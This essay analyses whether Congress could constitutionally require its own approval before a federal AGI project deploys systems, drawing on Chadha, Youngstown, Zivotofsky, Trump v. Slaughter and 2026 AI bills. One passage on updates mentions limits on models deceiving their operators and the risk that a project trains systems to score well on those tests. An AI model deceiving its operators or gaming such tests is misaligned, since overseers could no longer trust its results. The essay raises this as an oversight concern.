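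Critics call the REINS Act a disguised one-chamber veto. An agency usually writes a rule because an earlier statute requires it to. Under the bill, a majority in either chamber could block the rule by not approving it, which would have the same effect on everyone involved as a legislative veto. The critics add that Congress would be interfering with the President's duty to carry out the laws, since the earlier statute would still be in force but the agency could not comply with it.

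Congress doesn't have to let agencies make rules at all, so the bill's defenders argue that it can let agencies propose rules and decide for itself which ones become law. Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, described such an arrangement in 1984 as a way to replace the legislative veto without violating the Constitution.

The defenders have the stronger argument. Critics are right that an approval law has a similar practical effect to the legislative veto, but Justice White relied on practical effect when he defended that veto in 1983, and he lost. The majority focused on who had acted and by what procedure. Judges who take that approach would struggle to strike down an approval law that follows the required procedure just because it gives one chamber as much influence as the veto did.

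No court has ruled on the question, because the REINS Act has never taken effect. An AGI statute would be easier to defend, because the REINS Act would take back a power that agencies already have and are sometimes required to use, whereas a new AGI project would never have had the power to deploy without approval. A President might still claim that some deployments, especially in war, need no permission from Congress, but that claim would apply to any statute that restricted them.

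### Counting the votes

The difference between approval and disapproval is clearest in the number of votes each side needs. The figures below assume that every seat is filled, every member votes, and the President wants the deployment.

| Rule in the statute | Votes that stop the deployment | Votes that let it go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| The project may deploy unless Congress passes a law against it | 290 representatives and 67 senators | 146 representatives or 34 senators |
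| The project may deploy only if Congress passes a law for it, and senators cannot filibuster | 218 representatives or 51 senators | 218 representatives and 50 senators, if the Vice President breaks the tie |
| The same, but senators can filibuster | 218 representatives or 41 senators | 218 representatives and 60 senators |

To block a deployment, opponents need two-thirds of both chambers under a disapproval rule, but only a simple majority of one chamber under an approval rule. If senators can filibuster an approval bill, a minority of the Senate can block the deployment. Missing the vote to end debate also helps the opponents, because ending debate takes 60 votes regardless of how many senators attend.

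Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that the incoming Democratic majority in Congress, elected in the November 2026 midterms, is eager to regulate the AI industry. If a disapproval law covered an AGI project, President Trump could keep deploying its systems as long as a third of either chamber supported him, whereas an approval law would require him to win Democratic votes for each system.

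The Senate's voting rule matters more when the President's party holds both chambers. If a simple majority is enough, approval could become a formality, and the opposition party might have little influence over how the government uses the world's most powerful systems. A filibuster would give that party a say, but it would also let 41 senators block a useful, well-tested system to win an unrelated concession.

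The table leaves out the people who decide what Congress votes on. If the Speaker never schedules a vote on an approval bill, the deployment cannot go ahead, and no one has to vote against it. A committee chairman may be able to block the bill even earlier. The REINS Act guards against this by providing for a prompt vote. An AGI statute could do the same, although each chamber controls its own procedure and could later change the rule.

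Procedures that guarantee a vote usually forbid amendments. O'Keefe wants Congress to be able to change the terms of a deployment, and amending the bill is the normal way to do that. Congress could have both a guaranteed vote and a say in the terms if the project negotiated with the committees while it was still testing a system, then submitted the final terms for a yes or no vote. Most members would then have no part in setting the terms, which would depend heavily on who sat on the committees.

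### What the AI bills in Congress would do

The AI OVERWATCH Act deals with exports of AI chips, but its methods would also suit an AGI project. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) describes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved 42–2 on 21 January 2026. The Commerce Department would have to notify one committee in each chamber before it licensed a sale of certain chips, such as Nvidia's H200, to China, Russia or another listed country. It would have to give at least 30 days' notice, or 60 during the summer recess. Congress could use that time to pass a joint resolution disapproving the sale. If it didn't, the department could issue the licence.

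This report-and-wait provision is borrowed from the law on arms sales, under which Congress has never blocked a sale. Khawam accepts that opponents would need enough votes to override a veto, but he thinks the rule would still make the administration use political capital on every controversial sale and bring its decisions into public view. An AGI project that had to announce each deployment 30 days ahead would face similar pressure, unless it could classify the notice.

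For more powerful chips, the bill orders the Commerce Department to refuse. It gives the department no exceptions and the President no waiver, so Congress would make the decision itself in advance. However, two years after the administration submitted a strategy for staying ahead of China in AI, the department could start changing the technical thresholds that define the banned chips. It would need the agreement of other agencies and would have to consult Congress for 30 days, but it would not need Congress's approval.

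In the Washington Examiner's *Say no to veto* (2026), Mario Ottero of Americans for Prosperity, a free-market campaign group, complains that the bill would give Congress "veto power" over export licences. That is misleading, because Congress would have to pass a law to stop a sale of H200s, and the President could veto it. Ottero also fears gridlock, but if Congress were deadlocked, the sale would go through once the waiting period ended. His criticism would apply much better to O'Keefe's plan, under which a deadlock would block every major deployment.

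The Sanders-Casar bill, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026, is far more drastic. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the text permanently bans building or deploying AI that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, as well as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Most versions of an AGI project would quickly fall under the ban. Only a later law could lift it, so Congress would keep this decision for itself, and such a law would be much like one of O'Keefe's approval statutes.

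For other advanced systems, the bill would leave the decision to the executive branch. Development would pause immediately until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would then submit their plans to the department before starting work and get its final approval before releasing a system to the public. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary issued before they introduced the bill, Sanders and Casar say the department would be a cabinet-level agency with an expert advisory board.

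The approval rule might restrain private companies considerably but do very little to stop a President who wanted to deploy the government's own system, since the President could normally dismiss the department's secretary. The sponsors' summary also applies the ban to any "person or entity". Courts presume that "person" in a statute doesn't include the federal government unless Congress indicates otherwise, so if Congress wants a bill to bind a federal AGI project, it should say so in the bill.

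Sanders has also introduced a bill that does leave the later decision to Congress. According to its title, published in March (U.S. Senate, 2026), the bill would halt construction of new data centres until Congress enacts legislation that "safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence". No department could end that halt by writing rules. But people could disagree about whether a given law safeguards the public well enough to end it. O'Keefe avoids this problem by having each statute name the deployment it approves.

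| Proposal | Who decides in a particular case | What happens if Congress does nothing more |
|---|---|---|
| O'Keefe's plan | Congress, by a new law | The system stays off |
| AI OVERWATCH Act, chips like the H200 | The Commerce Department, unless Congress passes a law | The sale may go ahead |
| AI OVERWATCH Act, the most powerful chips | Congress, in the original law | The department must refuse the sale |
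| Sanders-Casar bill, superintelligence | Congress, in the original law | The ban stays |
| Sanders-Casar bill, other advanced AI | The new department | The department may approve the system |
| Sanders's data centre bill | Congress, by a new law | Construction stays halted |

Neither the AI OVERWATCH Act nor the Sanders-Casar bill would require Congress to approve individual systems. In September, Cappelletti wrote that the Sanders-Casar bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress (*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). Its prospects have improved since the election, though Wilkins doubts whether moderate Democrats will support it. Any bill that hasn't passed before the new Congress meets in January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

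### Gridlock and emergencies

O'Keefe regards Congress's weakness as perhaps the best objection to his plan. Congress is unpopular, polarised and slow, and giving it more to do might stop the government from using AI well. He answers that AI will transform the executive branch in any case, and that he can hardly imagine this going well without much closer oversight from Congress. This is a good reason to want a better Congress, but it doesn't show that the present one could pass a sensible law for each deployment.

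The objection is weaker for an AGI project, which might need only a few approvals a year, and some delay is worth accepting for deployments that are hard to reverse. Congress passes a large defence bill nearly every year and could include approvals in it. But members would then have to accept or reject a deployment together with soldiers' pay, which falls well short of the close scrutiny O'Keefe has in mind.

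Congress has exercised detailed control before. Early Congresses set the number of troops and even their daily rations, and today's Congress takes a close interest in major weapons purchases. But members often defend a weapons programme because it employs people in their districts, so an AGI project with data centres in enough states might win approval rather easily.

Speed is a more serious problem. If another country attacked American networks with a new AI system, the project might have the best defence but be unable to wait for Congress to pass an Act. The arms sales law lets the President skip congressional review in an emergency. The AI OVERWATCH Act has no such exception for the most powerful chips, and Khawam finds that defensible because he can think of no emergency that would require selling them to an adversary. But an emergency that would require deploying a defensive system is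 much easier to imagine.

An AGI statute probably needs an emergency exception, which O'Keefe doesn't propose. The statute could let the President use a system for 30 days if the system had already passed the required tests and the President certified the emergency in writing. After that, the deployment would have to end unless Congress had passed a law to continue it. This would be lawful because the original statute, rather than a vote of one chamber, would end the deployment. The period would need to be short, or the armed forces might come to depend on the system.

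### Secrets and expertise

Congress publishes its laws, and a law that described a new military system in detail would be useful to an enemy. Intelligence spending laws partly solve this problem by referring to a classified schedule that members can read in a secure room. A statute approving a deployment could do the same, but members would then vote on terms that the public could not see, and many might vote without reading them.

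O'Keefe proposes a Congressional AI Research Office to help members understand what they are approving. It would employ technical experts, some with security clearances, and give them secure computers for examining classified systems. Members could also try prototypes there. The majority and the minority would have separate staffs, plus some shared nonpartisan experts, so that each party had advisers it trusted. The majority's staff would get more money, with protections for the minority. Congress once had an Office of Technology Assessment that did similar work, but stopped funding it in the 1990s.

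The office would raise no constitutional problem as long as it only gave advice, because members of Congress would still make the decision by passing a law. Later, when members grew tired of voting on routine changes, they would be tempted to let the office certify them. An office that worked for Congress could not hold that power, for the same reason that the Comptroller General could not set the budget cuts.

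It is less clear whether the office could give good advice. O'Keefe is surely right that judging claims about a particular system is easier than writing rules for every system in advance. But the office he proposes would have to rely heavily on tests run by the executive branch and outside groups, and the people seeking approval would know the system best. It would help if the statute gave the office direct access to each system so that it could rerun the most important tests itself.

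### Deciding what needs approval

Any approval rule must define what needs approval, and the executive branch would be the first to interpret that definition. Officials who wanted to avoid a vote could call a deployment a test or divide it into several small ones. Drafters can use a numerical threshold instead, as the Sanders-Casar bill does when it defines an advanced system as one trained with 10^25 or more computing operations. Such a threshold is clear, but it becomes outdated as developers learn to build more capable systems with less computing. The bill would let the secretary of the new department adjust the threshold, according to Wilkins. If a federal project were subject to the same arrangement, an official whom the President can dismiss could decide when the President needs Congress's approval.

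Numerical thresholds also encourage companies to design products that fall just below them. Nvidia made its H20 chip to stay under an earlier export threshold. The AI OVERWATCH Act's drafters responded with a stricter rule for chips first marketed after 1 January 2026, which Nvidia could not escape by making its next chip slightly weaker. An AGI statute could require approval both for any system above a fixed amount of computing and for any system, however small, that the project used for a listed purpose such as choosing military targets.

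Sanders and Casar's summary covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, while Stan describes the later text as covering only systems that exceed it. A system about as good as people at most work would meet the first definition but perhaps not the second.

O'Keefe would rely on penalties to make officials respect the limits. But the Justice Department answers to the President and is unlikely to prosecute people for a deployment that the President ordered. Its lawyers might also advise beforehand that the system needed no approval, which would make it hard to prove that officials wilfully broke the law. The threat of penalties would probably work better against companies, which have to worry about prosecution under the next administration.

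Updates are perhaps the hardest part to get right. A company may change a model many times a year, and Congress can't pass a law each time. O'Keefe would have each approval list the changes the agency may make. He would allow repairs, better security and a more convenient interface, but forbid the agency to adapt the system for riskier uses. That works for ordinary software, but retraining an AI system can change how it behaves across many tasks even when its stated use stays the same.

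Congress could tie the approval to test results as well as to a list of changes. The project might replace a model freely as long as the new version stayed within statutory limits on, for example, deceiving its operators or helping to design weapons. A version that exceeded a limit would need a new law. The project could still train its systems to do well on those particular tests, so the advisers in Congress would need to know if scores improved suspiciously fast.

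### What a later Congress could do

O'Keefe concedes that the law creating his process could not limit how much later Congresses approve. He hopes that each request would be specific. But a later Congress could pass a one-sentence law allowing the AGI project to deploy any system that its director considered safe, and that law would be as constitutional as a careful, separate statute for each deployment. This might happen after an attack, or when one party held the presidency and both chambers. Congress would then face the recovery problem again.

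Congress can't stop a later Congress from changing an ordinary statute, but it can make this harder to do by accident. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, a spending law doesn't authorise a war unless it specifically says so. An AGI statute could likewise say that funding the project doesn't count as approving a deployment, and that a later law approves one only if it names the system and the use. In *Dorsey v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court confirmed that a later Congress may ignore instructions of this kind, even without saying so expressly. Still, they would make it harder for government lawyers to claim that Congress had approved a new system merely by funding the project.

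## The view that some deployments are the President's alone to decide

A law that approves one deployment at a time follows the procedure that the Supreme Court required in *INS v. Chadha*. It could still be unconstitutional if the Constitution gives the decision to the President. Defenders of presidential power make this argument mainly about war, intelligence and diplomacy. They object that Congress has intruded on the President's powers, and they would object even if both chambers had passed the law unanimously.

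The Office of Legal Counsel treats this complaint separately from the ones that defeated the legislative veto and the airport board. Under its 1996 memorandum, a law is simply invalid if it departs from the Constitution's fixed procedures or gives executive power to Congress or its agents. Any other law faces a milder test, based on how far it prevents the executive branch from doing its constitutional job. A law that interferes with that job may still survive if Congress has a good enough reason.

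A President would also win less with this argument, because it might exempt only some deployments. If the example statute required a new Act of Congress, a court might exempt a weapon in wartime but keep the requirement for a system that processed pension claims. A requirement for a committee's consent would be void for every deployment.

### Truman and the steel mills

In April 1952, while American troops were fighting in Korea, the steelworkers' union called a national strike. Hours before it was due to begin, President Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. *Power and Immunity in Youngstown and Trump v. United States* (2026), an essay in the University of Pennsylvania's law review, recounts how the administration claimed sweeping emergency powers in court and lost. Justice Hugo Black wrote the majority opinion, but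 the most influential opinion is the concurrence by Justice Robert Jackson, who had been Franklin Roosevelt's attorney general.

Jackson, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer* (1952), sorted presidential acts by what Congress had done about them:

- If Congress has authorised the act, the President can rely on his own powers and on everything Congress can delegate. Courts will strongly presume that the act is lawful.
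- If Congress has neither authorised nor forbidden the act, the President has only his own powers. Both branches may have some authority here, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight".
- If the act goes against the will of Congress, the President has only his own powers, minus any that Congress has over the subject. His power is then "at its lowest ebb".

Truman's seizure belonged at the bottom of the list, where the President's legal position is weakest, because Congress had passed laws on how the government could take over property and he had followed none of them. An AGI deployment without the required approval would belong there too. If the example statute created the project and told it to deploy its systems, but left out the one sentence about approval, the same deployment would be at the top, where the President's position is strongest.

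A President in that position can win only by showing that the power is exclusive, meaning that Congress may not limit it by statute. It isn't enough to show that the President could have acted if Congress had said nothing. Most people accept that a President may repel a sudden attack without waiting for a law, but that doesn't mean Congress can't regulate the weapons used. Jackson warned courts to treat any claim to a "conclusive and preclusive" power with caution, because accepting one takes the subject away from Congress.

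Truman's lawyers had relied partly on his position as commander in chief. Jackson replied that sending troops to Korea did not make the President "Commander in Chief of the country, its industries and its inhabitants". He said that supplying the armed forces was mainly Congress's job, and he supposed nobody doubted that Congress could take over war supply as a government enterprise. A federal AGI project that built systems for the military would be much like that.

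But Jackson also said he would give the President the widest latitude to command the forces, at least when they were turned against the outside world. Either side in a dispute over a military AI system could cite him.

### The passport case

In 2015, the Supreme Court for the first time struck down an Act of Congress for intruding on the President's power over foreign affairs. The Congressional Research Service's *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* traces the case to a 2002 law that told the State Department to list "Israel" as the birthplace on the passports of Americans born in Jerusalem if they asked. The department's practice was to write just "Jerusalem", because the United States took no position on which country the city belonged to. President George W. Bush signed the law but announced that he would treat the instruction as advice, and the department refused when Menachem Zivotofsky's parents asked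 for the change.

The Court ruled 6–3 for the department. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for five justices, concluded that the President alone decides which foreign governments the United States recognises. The Constitution does not mention recognition, but it tells the President to receive ambassadors, which in the 1780s amounted to recognising the country that sent them. Kennedy added that other governments need a single, clear answer about whether the United States recognises them, and that Congress had mostly accepted the President's control of the subject. He also held that Congress could not make the President contradict a recognition decision in an official document.

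The administration had asked for much more, including exclusive authority over diplomatic relations, but Kennedy refused. He also played down *Curtiss-Wright*, a 1936 case that executive branch lawyers often quote because it calls the President the nation's "sole organ" in foreign relations. In that case Congress had given the President the power he used, so the Court did not need to decide what he could do in defiance of Congress.

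The passport case would therefore protect few AGI deployments from a congressional veto. Suppose the project built a system to correspond with foreign governments. Congress could not require the system to describe Jerusalem as part of Israel if the President had decided otherwise. But a statute that kept the system switched off until Congress approved it would not make the President say anything, and diplomats could still write the letters themselves.

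Justice Antonin Scalia warned in dissent that reasoning from the need to speak with one voice will always favour a single President over a Congress of 535 members. A President could make the same argument about almost any decision in a crisis. The Congressional Research Service also thought the Court's approach might help the executive branch in later disputes, even though the holding was narrow.

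### Exclusive powers in *Trump v. United States*

Chief Justice Roberts dissented in the passport case, objecting that the Court had never before accepted a President's open defiance of a statute in foreign affairs. Nine years later he wrote the Court's opinion in *Trump v. United States* (2024), which relied on the President's exclusive powers to give former Presidents some immunity from prosecution. Roberts named three such powers: pardoning offenders, removing executive officials and recognising foreign governments. For pardons he cited a post-Civil War case in which the Court struck down a law that stopped former rebels from using a pardon to help recover their property.

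He also listed commanding the armed forces and overseeing intelligence and diplomacy among the President's duties, but he did not say that Congress cannot regulate them. The opinion is therefore weaker support than one might expect for a President who claims sole authority to deploy a battlefield system.

The argument for exclusive presidential control is stronger for domestic uses. Roberts treated decisions about whom to investigate and prosecute as the President's alone, and O'Keefe would require approval for AI used in that work. A President could argue that if Congress may not interfere with the choice of whom to prosecute, it may not control the system that helps make that choice. The better answer is that Congress already decides what counts as a crime and which methods investigators may use. A law that bars prosecutors from using an untested system would still leave them free to choose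 their cases.

Vladeck's *The Broader Article II Implications of the Trump Immunity Ruling* and *Power and Immunity in Youngstown and Trump v. United States* both criticize Roberts for using Jackson's phrase about conclusive and preclusive powers but dropping his warning about them. *Power and Immunity* also discusses a reading of the ruling, set out by the law professor Trevor Morrison, under which Congress could not restrict any of the President's dealings with officials who carry out the law. On that reading, a President could order the project's director to switch on a system, and no statute could forbid the order. The essay argues that the Court can't have meant this, because the reading would destroy the steel case, which Roberts repeatedly cited with approval. That seems right, though a President's lawyers need only find the broad reading plausible to act on it.

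### The case for the President in war

The strongest argument for the President starts from the premise that Congress provides an army and the commander in chief directs it. Chief Justice Salmon Chase drew this line in a separate opinion in *Ex parte Milligan* (1866), writing that Congress may pass any law needed to fight a war except one that interferes with "the command of the forces and the conduct of campaigns". A law requiring an Act of Congress before a general could use artillery at a particular battle would plainly interfere. Defenders of presidential power think an approval rule for military AI could interfere in the same way.

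If Congress approved a system that coordinates air defences, an enemy might find a way to fool it during a war. The project might have a better version ready, but under the example statute that version would need its own approval. One chamber could keep the weaker system in use by failing to vote, even while aircraft were being lost. Choosing between two available weapons during a battle is among the decisions closest to the core of military command.

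The need for secrecy strengthens the argument, since even a public debate over a new cyber weapon would reveal to the enemy that it exists. The framers also seem to have wanted the President to be able to respond quickly. An early draft of the Constitution gave Congress the power to "make" war, and the Convention changed this to "declare" so that the President could repel sudden attacks.

Del Terzo (2026), in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, finds some support for this view in Justice Gorsuch's opinion in the tariff case. As Del Terzo reads it, a court should ask whether the President would have any power left if the statute he relied on did not authorise the act. He had none over tariffs, but he has some over troop deployments because the Constitution gives him some military authority directly. Advanced chips fall somewhere between, because the President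 has no power of his own to stop a company from selling civilian technology abroad but might claim some over technology with clear military uses.

In the tariff case, however, the Court was interpreting a grant of power from Congress. It did not decide what happens when Congress has forbidden something. Justice Kavanaugh also objected that sorting foreign affairs powers in this way would be "novel and jurisprudentially chaotic", so the distinction itself may not last.

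### Congress's powers over the armed forces

The Constitution gives Congress more military powers than it gives the President. Congress declares war, raises armies, maintains the navy and makes rules for governing both. Jackson thought the power to make rules might "to some unknown extent impinge upon even command functions". Congress has used that power to write the code of military justice, which sets many of the rules for how commanders may treat their own troops.

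Two wartime rulings support Congress. During an undeclared naval war with France, Congress allowed the navy to seize American ships sailing to French ports. President John Adams's administration told captains also to stop ships sailing from those ports. In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), the Supreme Court held a captain liable for a seizure that the order allowed but the statute didn't. In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), the Court struck down the military commissions President Bush had created to try terrorism suspects, because they broke rules that Congress had set.

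Neither case involved the choice of a weapon during a battle, so Chase's line may still hold there. But both cases make it very hard to argue that a statute stops applying just because the country is at war.

The Posse Comitatus Act, which O'Keefe uses as a model, is an even closer precedent for some deployments. Since 1878 it has limited what the commander in chief may order soldiers to do by banning the use of the army for domestic policing, and Congress has made exceptions by law. Jackson cited the ban as evidence that Congress controls the use of military power at home. A statute barring the project from using a military AI system to police American cities would follow the same pattern.

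Defenders of Congress can also point out that the AGI project would exist only because of statutes. The President has no power of his own to spend money, as Del Terzo stresses, and the project would need a great deal of it. They argue that if Congress may refuse to build a system, it may surely build one and limit its use.

This argument is good but goes too far if taken literally. Congress does not have to create a tank division, but it could not create one on condition that the Speaker command it. The power to withhold something does not include the power to attach any condition to it. A limit is easier to defend when it describes the system Congress is providing, as when a statute funds a defensive system and forbids its use for attacks, than when it makes the President return to Congress before each mission.

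### Who may decide to use nuclear weapons first

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of the same problem. Congress created the programme and pays for the weapons, and their use could destroy the country, yet the President can order a launch without anyone else's agreement. In 1972, while the Senate was debating limits on the President's war powers, Senator William Fulbright proposed an amendment requiring Congress's authorisation for any first use of nuclear weapons. The Senate rejected it by a wide margin.

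In *Presidential First Use Is Unlawful* (1984), Jeremy Stone, who ran the Federation of American Scientists, argued that a President fighting a conventional war should need the consent of a committee of congressional leaders before using nuclear weapons first. His argument rests on the claim that turning a conventional war into a nuclear one is more like starting a new war than choosing a weapon. Like a committee veto, his proposal offered speed and secrecy.

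The Supreme Court had decided *Chadha* the year before, and much of the debate that followed was about whether the committee would be constitutional under that ruling. Law professor William Banks examined the question in a 1986 article, and Peter Raven-Hansen collected arguments on several sides in *First Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1987). A defender of the committee could say that the veto cases were about supervising agencies, while the committee would use Congress's own power over war. If Congress may give part of that power to the President, perhaps it may also give part to its leaders.

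This defence was doubtful in the 1980s and is weaker now. When Congress declares war, it passes a joint resolution and sends it to the President, so a few leaders who lifted a ban on their own would skip that procedure. The Court's 1991 ruling on the airport board also applies to the committee, whether consent to a nuclear strike is an executive or a legislative decision. These objections would defeat the committee even if the Constitution gave Congress complete control over nuclear weapons.

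The Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act, which Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu first introduced in 2016, would forbid spending money on a first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. They have reintroduced it several times without success. Because only a declaration of war could lift the ban, it is not a legislative veto, and the only serious constitutional question is whether the decision to strike first is the President's alone.

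Whether the decision is the President's alone probably depends on the situation. A surprise attack on a country at peace with the United States would start a war, and Congress has the power to declare war. The President's claim is much stronger if the United States is already fighting and an enemy seems about to launch its missiles. The bill would count an American strike as first use until the President determined that the enemy had launched, so it could forbid the President to destroy those missiles on the ground. No court has ruled on such a law, and a court is very unlikely to do so in the minutes available.

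An AGI statute has an advantage over the nuclear bill because preparing a major deployment would usually take months. Congress could approve or reject the system before any crisis, and the President could then decide when to use an approved system. The President already has nuclear weapons, so the only decision left for Congress to share is whether to fire them.

### The 2026 bills on military AI

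Members of Congress have recently been more interested in rules for military AI than in approving particular systems. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports. Anthropic refused to drop its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon retaliated.

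Several senators then proposed to put such limits into law. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would bar the Pentagon from using AI in three ways, including for domestic mass surveillance and to launch nuclear weapons, according to her office's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026). Her office writes that the decision to launch should stay "solely with the Commander in Chief". A President would therefore find it awkward to attack the bill as an intrusion on military command, although one who wanted an automatic system to retaliate after a surprise attack might still object. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would also heavily regulate fully autonomous weapons, according to Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026). She had no co-sponsors when she announced it, and planned to offer parts of it as amendments to the annual defence bill.

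The proposal that has gone furthest is in that defence bill. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft that would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" over autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association notes that a Pentagon directive already uses this phrase without clearly defining it. Under the draft, human operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. The draft would also require records of how a system selects targets, and a store of data on failures and near misses. It would ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon but not, as Gillibrand had wanted, from choosing nuclear targets. Most of the text came from Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it.

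By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, but the Senate still had only its committee's version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

The Pentagon's reply to Anthropic was mainly about policy. It said its guidelines already prohibited mass surveillance and autonomous decisions to kill, according to BGR's *This New AI Bill Would Do More Than Just Ban Surveilling Americans*. That reply is compatible with Congress having the power to impose the same limits by law. Congress might want to do so because a later Secretary can change a guideline with an order, as Hegseth's instruction on vendors suggests.

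A President could sign a bill and still object to it on constitutional grounds. In 2005 President Bush signed a ban on the cruel treatment of detainees and said he would interpret it consistently with his powers as commander in chief. He did much the same with the passport law, which Congress enacted again in several spending bills. Whenever he objected specifically to the provision, he called it an unconstitutional burden on foreign relations or an interference with recognition, and the State Department followed his position. The Supreme Court did not settle the passport dispute until 2015, thirteen years after the original law.

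A President could therefore accept an AGI project and announce on the same day that the approval condition was only advisory for military systems. Congress can't prevent such a statement, but it can make the condition harder to treat as advice by writing the statute so that the project has no authority or money for a major deployment without approval. An official who went ahead would then have to defend spending money that Congress had not provided, as well as disobeying an instruction.

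### Four deployments compared

The President's claim is much stronger for some uses of AI than for others.

| What the system does | What the President could rely on besides a statute | Strength of the claim to decide alone |
|---|---|---|
| Decides claims for welfare benefits | Almost nothing | Very weak |
| Searches Americans' data for threats | The duty to protect the country from attack | Weak |
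| Attacks foreign computer networks | Command of the forces and a share of foreign affairs | Moderate, and stronger in response to an attack |
| Directs units in a battle | Command of the forces | Strong during the battle, weaker beforehand |

Congress creates benefit payments and routinely tells agencies how to decide who gets them. A President might argue that choosing software is part of carrying out the law, but the same reasoning would exempt agencies from most of the procedures Congress has given them.

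Surveillance has already produced a dispute of this kind. In 1978 Congress required the government to get orders from a special court before wiretapping people in the United States for foreign intelligence. After the attacks of September 2001, President Bush secretly authorised some wiretapping without those orders. When the programme became public, the Justice Department argued that Congress had implicitly allowed it, and that the 1978 law would be unconstitutional if it prohibited the wiretapping. The administration put the programme under the special court in 2007, and the Supreme Court never ruled on the argument. The President's legal claim was weak, since the wiretaps were inside the country and Congress had legislated on that subject, but the programme still ran for years. An AGI project could likewise run a classified system for years on a weak legal claim if no one outside the executive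 branch knew about it.

The arguments are more evenly balanced for attacks on foreign networks. Congress already legislates on this subject by requiring the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees within 48 hours of certain sensitive cyber operations, but notice after an operation is much less of a burden than approval before it. An unprovoked attack that shut down another country's power grid might start a war, which gives Congress a strong reason to insist on approval. If that country had attacked first, the President could claim the power to repel the attack, and a rule that required an Act of Congress for each response would be vulnerable to constitutional challenge.

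An approval rule is most likely to fail when applied to battlefield command, but a court would probably consider when and how the rule applied. A statute that required the project to get approval for a command system in peacetime, after testing, would look like an ordinary decision about what equipment the armed forces may have. If the statute also required approval to move the system from one front to another, Congress would be conducting the campaign. Drafters could reduce the risk by having each approval cover a type of use, such as coordinating air defences, along with the updates needed to keep the system working as the enemy adapts. The President would then decide where and when to use it.

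## The view that approval should be shared among officials outside Congress

An Act of Congress is a slow way to approve a system that coordinates air defences. Congress could instead name the approvers in advance and leave each decision to them. The AGI project could begin a major deployment only if a board, two Cabinet officers, a governor or a judge agreed. No member or agent of Congress would take part, so the rules under which the courts struck down the legislative veto and the airport board would not apply. The approvers could see classified evidence and decide within days, and a board could include people who understand AI.

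This approach also makes the project harder to misuse, because a President who wanted to turn a system on political opponents would need accomplices. The armed forces already apply the idea at lower ranks, requiring two officers to act together to launch a missile. But the President appoints most of the people a statute might name. Until June 2026, Congress could give board members some independence by barring the President from firing them without a good reason.

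### The dismissal of Rebecca Slaughter

When Congress created the Federal Trade Commission in 1914, it gave the commission five members with seven-year terms and allowed no more than three from one party. The President could dismiss a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". A bipartisan AGI board would probably have had much the same rules.

President Trump nominated Slaughter, a Democrat, in 2018. In March 2025 he dismissed her and the only other Democrat, Alvaro Bedoya. He said their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of anything on the statute's list. A district judge ordered Slaughter's reinstatement. The Supreme Court put that order on hold and, on 29 June 2026, ruled 6–3 for the President.

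Chief Justice Roberts began with Article II, which gives the executive power to one person. Most state governors at the time could act only with the consent of a council, and the framers rejected that arrangement. In Roberts's view, the officers who help a President run the government use the President's power, not their own. The President can answer to voters for what they do only if the President can dismiss them. Roberts found support in the laws of 1789 that set up the first departments, which Congress wrote on the assumption that the President could remove their heads. He also relied on *Myers v. United States* (1926), in which the Court struck down a law requiring the Senate's consent before a President could dismiss a postmaster.

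The main obstacle was *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), in which the Court unanimously upheld trade commissioners' protection from removal. The Court reasoned that the commission used no executive power because it mostly helped Congress by investigating and helped the courts by advising on remedies. Roberts called this description almost fictional. The commission now writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies for penalties that can reach billions of dollars. The Court had since held that all of this is executive work. Roberts concluded that *Humphrey's* applies only to agencies with no executive power, and wrote that if anything more is left of the case, "we overrule it."

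An AGI board with the power to block deployments would almost certainly come under the new rule, even though it would restrain only the government and Roberts described executive power as carrying out Congress's instructions "against private parties". Deciding what a federal programme may do is, if anything, closer to the President's job than regulating companies is. Roberts accepted that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work, so a board that could only investigate and report to Congress, not stop a deployment, might keep its protection.

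### What the ruling left open

The Supreme Court did not define the limits of executive power. It left open whether Congress may protect the judges of specialised courts, such as the Tax Court, or officials whose work has traditionally been done outside the executive branch. Justice Clarence Thomas joined the rest of the opinion but not this part.

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) adds that the ruling did not directly address inferior officers, whom Congress has sometimes been allowed to protect from dismissal. Even so, it probably would not work to give the approval power to the project's chief safety officer, appointed by the Energy Secretary and removable only for cause. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court held that patent judges who were inferior officers could not make final decisions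 for the executive branch, and it made their decisions reviewable by a superior. A safety officer whom the Energy Secretary could overrule would not be independent of the President, who could dismiss the Secretary. If nobody could overrule the safety officer, a court would probably treat the position as that of a principal officer, whom the President must be free to dismiss.

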